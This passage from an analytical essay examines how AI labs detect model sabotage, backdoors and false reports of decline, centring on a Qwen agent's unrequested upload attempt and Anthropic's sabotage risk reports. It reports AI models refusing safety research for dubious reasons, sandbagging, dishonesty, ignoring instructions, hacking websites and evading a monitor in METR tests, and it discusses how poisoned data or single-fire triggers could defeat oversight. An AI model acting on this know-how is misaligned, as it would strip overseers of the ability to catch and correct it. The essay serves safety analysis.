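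Other evidence also favours an accident. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) reports that the address in Beijing did not exist. A competent attacker would have set up the address first, though someone else could register it later and collect whatever arrived. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated tasks. Сизов's *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (2026) explains that if Alibaba's simulations regularly saved files to the company's own cloud, the model could have learned to do so by default. A sceptic who examined Cohere's published records found strong evidence that the model invents suspicious addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

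Experience with AI agents probably helped people reach this judgement. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said that its own models had developed strange behaviours in training, and that it was hard to attribute intent to them. Such experience helps prevent false alarms, but it could also help an attacker, because experts who have seen a lot of odd behaviour with no malicious cause may dismiss behaviour that has one.

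The companies that investigated had commercial interests too. Cohere sells its own models to governments and would benefit if they became wary of free Chinese ones. Check Point sells products for securing AI agents, so it gains if customers worry about either confused or backdoored agents. These interests do not make the findings wrong, and Cohere released its records and a script so others could try to reproduce the behaviour. But neither company has Alibaba's training records, which would be the best evidence of intent. By 27 October, people had downloaded the model more than three million times and Alibaba had not commented, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026).

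### When the model had not got worse

The upload attempt in the Qwen case was real, although there was probably no backdoor. Users also report declines in quality that never happened. Willison mentions Anthropic's assurance that it does not alter a released model's weights without changing the version number. Users who believe this can rule out changed weights, a popular explanation for complaints about an unchanged version. But the assurance covers only the weights, and the 2025 faults were in the software that ran the models.

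In July 2023, when many people were complaining that GPT-4 had become less intelligent, Peter Welinder, then a vice president at OpenAI, denied it. He suggested that people who used the model more heavily began to notice problems they had not seen before. Users could then mistake their growing familiarity with the model's flaws for a change in the model. Welinder was defending his company's product and offered no data, but the idea is plausible. If it is right, some false alarms would come from the most experienced users.

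Measurements can mislead people in the same way. That month, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that every number in the test was prime. When they tried numbers that were not prime, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". GPT-4 had changed its usual guess, but it had been no better at the task in March. Even a careful user with a saved set of tests could have made the same mistake by relying on one type of question.

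Expectations can change how people judge a system that stays the same. In a 2023 experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT, 310 people talked to a chatbot after hearing that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. The descriptions affected how trustworthy and effective people found it, although the chatbot did not differ between the groups. Reading online that an assistant has become worse might have a similar effect. The participants talked to the chatbot only briefly, so the experiment does not show whether months of use make people more or less suggestible.

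Chance also produces false alarms. The developer in the earlier calculations gets 50 answers a day, and 5% of them are wrong, an average of two or three a day. On about three working days a year, at least seven will be wrong by chance. If a million developers use the same assistant, nearly 12,000 of them will get at least seven wrong answers on any working day. Many will post about it and find others who had the same experience that day. A company reading those posts would see thousands of consistent, sincere complaints about a model that had not changed.

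A simple, direct test of imagined decline would be to tell some regular users that their assistant had been updated when it had not, and compare their ratings with those of users who were told nothing. No such experiment appears to have been published for AI models, so nobody knows how many false alarms to expect from familiar users.

### Telling an attack from other causes

Even a correct report of a decline may reveal very little about its cause. Suppose that of every 100 real declines, 60 come from faults, 39 from business decisions such as a cheaper setting, and one from an attack. If all three lead to the same complaints about careless code, many complaints make it more likely that something changed. But the chance that a real decline came from an attack is still one in 100, no matter how many people complain or how experienced they are.

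A particular symptom can change those odds if some causes produce it much more often than others. A server fault is unlikely to make a chatbot insert the same political claim into answers about baseball, so Grok's users had good reason to suspect an instruction. They still could not tell whether xAI had approved it. An unrequested upload to a foreign server is also more suspicious than sloppy code. But Bot Mutiny reports that researchers in the Qwen case soon judged a quirk of training more likely than an attack. Check Point's replays later supported their judgment.

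For this reason, an operator can help investigators more by recording exactly what happened than by naming a culprit. Investigators can try to replay the event if the operator reports that "the agent tried to upload a file after writing that it would use no tools" and includes the prompt, the time and the model version. A report that "someone has hacked the assistant" leaves them nothing to replay, and if it turns out to be wrong, colleagues may take the next report less seriously.

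An organisation can limit the damage before it knows the cause. Wes recommends withholding broad autonomous authority from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next while the investigation continues, even though the evidence does not prove a backdoor. Writing detection rules doesn't require uploading files, so a company could remove the model's permission to upload and check that the task still works. This would prevent harmful uploads whether they came from a backdoor, a training quirk or a simple mistake.

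## How far AI laboratories rely on staff noticing

A company that wants to show that a model is safe has to predict that somebody would notice if anything went wrong. Anthropic has published several arguments of this kind since October 2025. In the first, it counted its employees' everyday use of Claude among the main ways it would catch a model secretly working against the company.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4's sabotage risk, which is the risk that it would take harmful actions by itself that later contributed to a catastrophe. For example, a model might spoil safety research, or leave a weakness in the company's code for a later model to exploit. They judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. Samuel Bowman, the first author, was also the auditor who correctly sorted five models in Anthropic's saboteur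 experiment.

### How the passage on everyday use changed

In the full text, published that October, Anthropic (2025) describes this under the heading "Informal monitoring in the course of ordinary internal usage". Employees use Claude extensively through its chat app and Claude Code, and they routinely report surprising behaviour with a thumbs-down button or in Slack channels. A new model usually goes through days or weeks of limited use before it becomes the default, and in the first few days people use it more cautiously and are especially inclined to report problems. Anthropic expected this ordinary use to be "one of the main ways" it would detect attempts at sabotage.

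Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, keeps the heading and most of the passage but drops that last sentence, about people using a new model more cautiously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader document from the same month, repeats the shortened passage word for word. Employees' reports still come first in the list of safeguards, but Anthropic adds that no safeguard gives very strong assurance on its own.

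The heading is gone from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's main form of after-the-fact monitoring was now an automated system in which other Claude models read records of employees' sessions. Anthropic still called human review important, but now because staff know the mistakes that Mythos Preview commonly makes, such as writing vulnerable code or overstating research results, and so have good reason to check its work.

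A smaller change supports the same conclusion. In February, Anthropic argued that if harmful instructions spread between hundreds of copies of Claude over a few days, at least one human operator would probably come across them. In April, it expected "some human operator or AI control researcher" to do so. These researchers specialise in containing models that might misbehave, and they read the sessions that the automated system selects.

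The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the automated system was still the main form of monitoring in the August 2026 report. Within a year, staff had gone from being one of the main ways to detect sabotage to supplementing software.

### The argument in four steps

The argument from everyday use can be set out as a chain:

1. Many people who know how Claude normally behaves use each new model every day, so some of them would encounter any sabotage.
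2. They would recognise it as strange.
3. They would report it.
4. Somebody would investigate and find out what was wrong.

Relying on staff to notice a problem requires every step to work, but only once. Anthropic says a handful of clear sabotage attempts could lead the company to withdraw a model from important work or watch it much more closely.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the four steps works 60% of the time. All four must work for an act of sabotage to be caught, so a single act would be caught only 13% of the time. The chance of catching at least one act would be 75% if there were ten and 94% if there were 20, so the argument is much stronger for a model that misbehaves often than for one that does so once. The calculation assumes that each act has an independent chance of being caught, which would not be true if everyone had the same habit of approving changes without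 reading them.

### Whether staff would see it and recognise it

According to the February reports, most users of Claude Code approve code changes and simple commands automatically, although Anthropic's employees often also skim or read the code.

Claude Code usually asks the user before it runs a command that is not on their approved list. Anthropic found this check weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task, and suggests that people become less careful because almost none of the commands they review are malicious. The problem affects people who build AI systems and know the risks, and it resembles that of the radiologists who missed more cancers when cancer was rare.

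Other evidence on recognition is mixed. Employees' reports helped reveal Mythos Preview's tendency to ignore instructions when it met a technical obstacle, but the automated system also found several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model sometimes refused to take part in safety research for dubious reasons. Anthropic had not identified this itself, though it says such refusals are rare in ordinary use. During the Claude Code incident of spring 2026, many staff were not using the public version.

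Anthropic is more confident that staff would notice sandbagging if it were frequent and severe, because researchers pay close attention to the quality of Claude's research. It accepts that they might miss rare or mild sandbagging, which it considers much less dangerous. For projects that are somebody's main priority, it expects selective sandbagging would be unlikely to lead to fundamentally wrong conclusions, or to more than quadruple the time needed to do a particular experiment correctly. This limit is loose, since a one-week experiment could take almost four weeks without exceeding it.

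In a survey of 16 staff about Opus 4.6, estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Much of that range probably reflects differences between jobs, but a moderate drop in a model's performance would still be hard to establish from impressions that vary this much.

### Whether they would report it and someone would investigate

Anthropic admits that it put "only modest effort" into checking how reliable employees' reports are, and it is not confident that it would learn of every important kind of problem in internal use. Without a more thorough check, few reports could mean that the model behaves well or that employees dismiss odd behaviour. The company could find out by planting harmless misbehaviour in employees' sessions, much as Evans and colleagues suggested for hospitals.

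The last step is weakest for the kind of evidence a backdoor would leave. Anthropic's staff are more likely to assign a full team to a major problem, such as models that cheat on their training tasks, than to investigate failures that are rare and have "no clear path to catastrophe". This is a reasonable use of their time, but the first visible sign of a backdoor might be a single strange action that did no damage.

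Anthropic has not tested how well its investigations would expose a misaligned model (one that works towards goals its developers did not intend). It expects them to catch blatant cases but thinks they might miss subtle ones that leave no clear proof. A report can also reach the right people without changing their decision, as when OpenAI released its GPT-4o update although expert testers had felt something was off.

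### Whether a model would give staff a second chance

Anthropic's April argument depends partly on the claim that if Mythos Preview ever attempted sabotage, it would probably do so more than once, which would give monitors several chances to catch it. The supporting calculation is based on a model that tries to act exactly once but decides separately at each opportunity.

If there are 100 good opportunities, the model's best strategy is to act on each with a probability of 1%. There is then a 37% chance that it never acts, a 37% chance that it acts exactly once and a 26% chance that it acts at least twice. Anthropic concludes that the model would more likely than not either never act or act at least twice, since those two chances add up to 63%.

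That is correct, but it does not show that a model that acts at all would probably do so more than once. In about 58% of the cases where this model acts, it acts only once. Anthropic adds that a real model would be unlikely to choose its rate so precisely. If it acted more often than intended, it would be more likely to repeat itself, but if it acted less often, an even larger share of those cases would involve only one act.

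None of this applies to a backdoor, which an attacker can arrange to fire only once.

### Backdoors and outside tampering

Anthropic does not claim that everyday use would expose a backdoor. In both the Opus 4.6 report and the April update, it expects narrowly targeted misbehaviour, including backdoors from deliberate data poisoning, to be "especially difficult to catch". It adds that a competent attacker could make the safeguards somewhat less effective by using poisoned data to teach the model detailed instructions for getting round them. In the April update, Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring relies "to a significant extent on security by obscurity", but thinks it very unlikely that anyone would poison the model with the most useful instructions.

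Anthropic uses real employee sessions to test new models, and sees this as some protection because the sessions are likely to include situations where a model could do serious harm. How much this helps against a backdoor depends on its trigger. Suppose that 2,000 employees each send 50 requests a day for ten working days, making a million requests in all. A trigger that appears in one request in 100,000 would occur about ten times. If employees noticed the backdoor 10% of the time it fired, the chance that at least one of them noticed would be 63%. If they noticed 1% of the time, the chance would be about 10%. If the trigger were the name of a customer's private codebase, employees would probably never type it.

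The reports mostly address dangers other than tampering. The pilot and the Opus 4.6 report exclude threats that centrally involve people deliberately causing harm. According to thezvi, Anthropic argued in August that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment was low, so it limited its main analysis to misalignment that arises naturally in training. Thezvi guesses that this is right for now but does not find it obvious, because someone could introduce a flaw for one purpose and cause much worse harm than they intended.

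The argument from everyday use is more reasonable for misalignment that arises naturally. A model with a persistent harmful goal would have to hide it in thousands of conversations about unrelated subjects, with people who had used its predecessors. Anthropic also had other reasons to doubt that its models could do this. When Opus 4.6 was tested on completing a secret task without alerting a monitor that could read its reasoning, it succeeded only 18% of the time. Even thezvi, who is sceptical of much of the August report, agrees that Anthropic would probably know about misalignment that affected a wide range of situations.

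Noticing by staff is also only one of several safeguards. In February, the others included automated monitoring, security controls on the files that contain the models, and human and automated review of code before it entered shared codebases. A weak safeguard can still be useful if the others fail in different circumstances. But some of these safeguards share a weakness, because an employee who approves commands without reading them may also review the resulting code hastily.

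### Automated monitoring and METR's tests

The automated system checks far more than people can. In February, it covered more than 90% of employees, examined at least 10% of their code edits and commands, and raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common false alarms and summarised the rest for a researcher, who also read about 20 full sessions. By April, researchers were reading about 50 a week. People still make the final judgement, based on what the software selects for them.

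METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined Anthropic's safeguards several times. It reviewed the pilot report with access to passages Anthropic had withheld from the public. In 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get harmful actions past the automated monitor. The table compares the monitor version in use when Mythos Preview was first deployed internally with a later one that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. For the first and third rows, testers grouped attacks by strategy or by how much help the attacker had.

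| Test of the monitor | Caught by the early version | Caught by the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-effort attacks by METR's tester | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| Best attack strategy by METR's tester | About 0% | About 0% |
| Attacks written by a model | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Attacks staged by Anthropic's staff | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. None was as severe as those the company already knew about, which thezvi considers more alarming than reassuring. Anthropic believes Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit such weaknesses, because it did not know about them and could not practise against the monitor. A human attacker who learned of them could build that knowledge into a poisoned model.

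Outside evaluators also use familiarity as evidence. Another METR review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, covers the February report's chapter on AI that speeds up research. Alongside formal measurements, METR's evidence includes "general impressions" of Opus 4.6's capabilities from the time since its public release. Ordinary use is well suited to judging capabilities, since it shows what a model can do much more readily than what it might be hiding.

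The automated monitoring system misses things that employees would be likely to notice, such as the deletion of their own computing jobs. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computers by mistake. The first stage of monitoring flagged both incidents, but the later stages did not pass them on to researchers, probably because they focused on catastrophic risks. According to thezvi, by August the later stages were cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases they also discarded most of the genuine alarms.

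Neither people nor software noticed a larger problem when it happened. Thezvi reports that during an evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and in three incidents hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review of old records, which it began after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The case is weak evidence about how well employees notice problems in their own work, because automated evaluations may have no regular user watching them.

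In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has also extended its automated monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

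### What happens when people stop reading the work

The argument from everyday use depends on people seeing what the model does, but they see a shrinking share of it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products. In April, Anthropic described people reviewing code before it entered shared codebases, but Thezvi infers from the August report that people no longer do most of these reviews.

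Suppose an engineer used to read 40 of the 50 changes Claude made each day, and now reads 20 of the 500 that a team of agents makes. At the old volume, an altered model that plants a flaw in one change in 1,000 would have planted one about every 20 working days, and the engineer would have read four out of five of them. At the new volume, it would plant one about every two working days, and the engineer would read one in 25. The engineer would therefore come across flaws half as often, even though the model was planting ten times as many.

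*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an essay on the August report, observes that people who supervise long tasks increasingly check progress scores, test results and the model's own summaries instead of the work itself. The model's summaries are not an independent source of information about its work.

Staff who relied on summaries would also gradually become less familiar with the model. Anthropic's staff know Mythos Preview's common mistakes because they have had to find and correct them. An engineer who joined after agents took over most of the reviewing would have had much less chance to learn them, and might know the assistant's tone but not how it usually writes code. Anthropic expects people to trust models with more unsupervised work as the models become more reliable, and says this will weaken its argument about sandbagging.

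Fewer people could also notice problems with some of the most capable models. The pilot report relied partly on customers, because Anthropic expected to hear from them about many of the most serious incidents. But Anthropic released Mythos Preview to only a small group of customers, and it plans to use Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than its successor Mythos 5, only internally, where no member of the public could report strange behavior.
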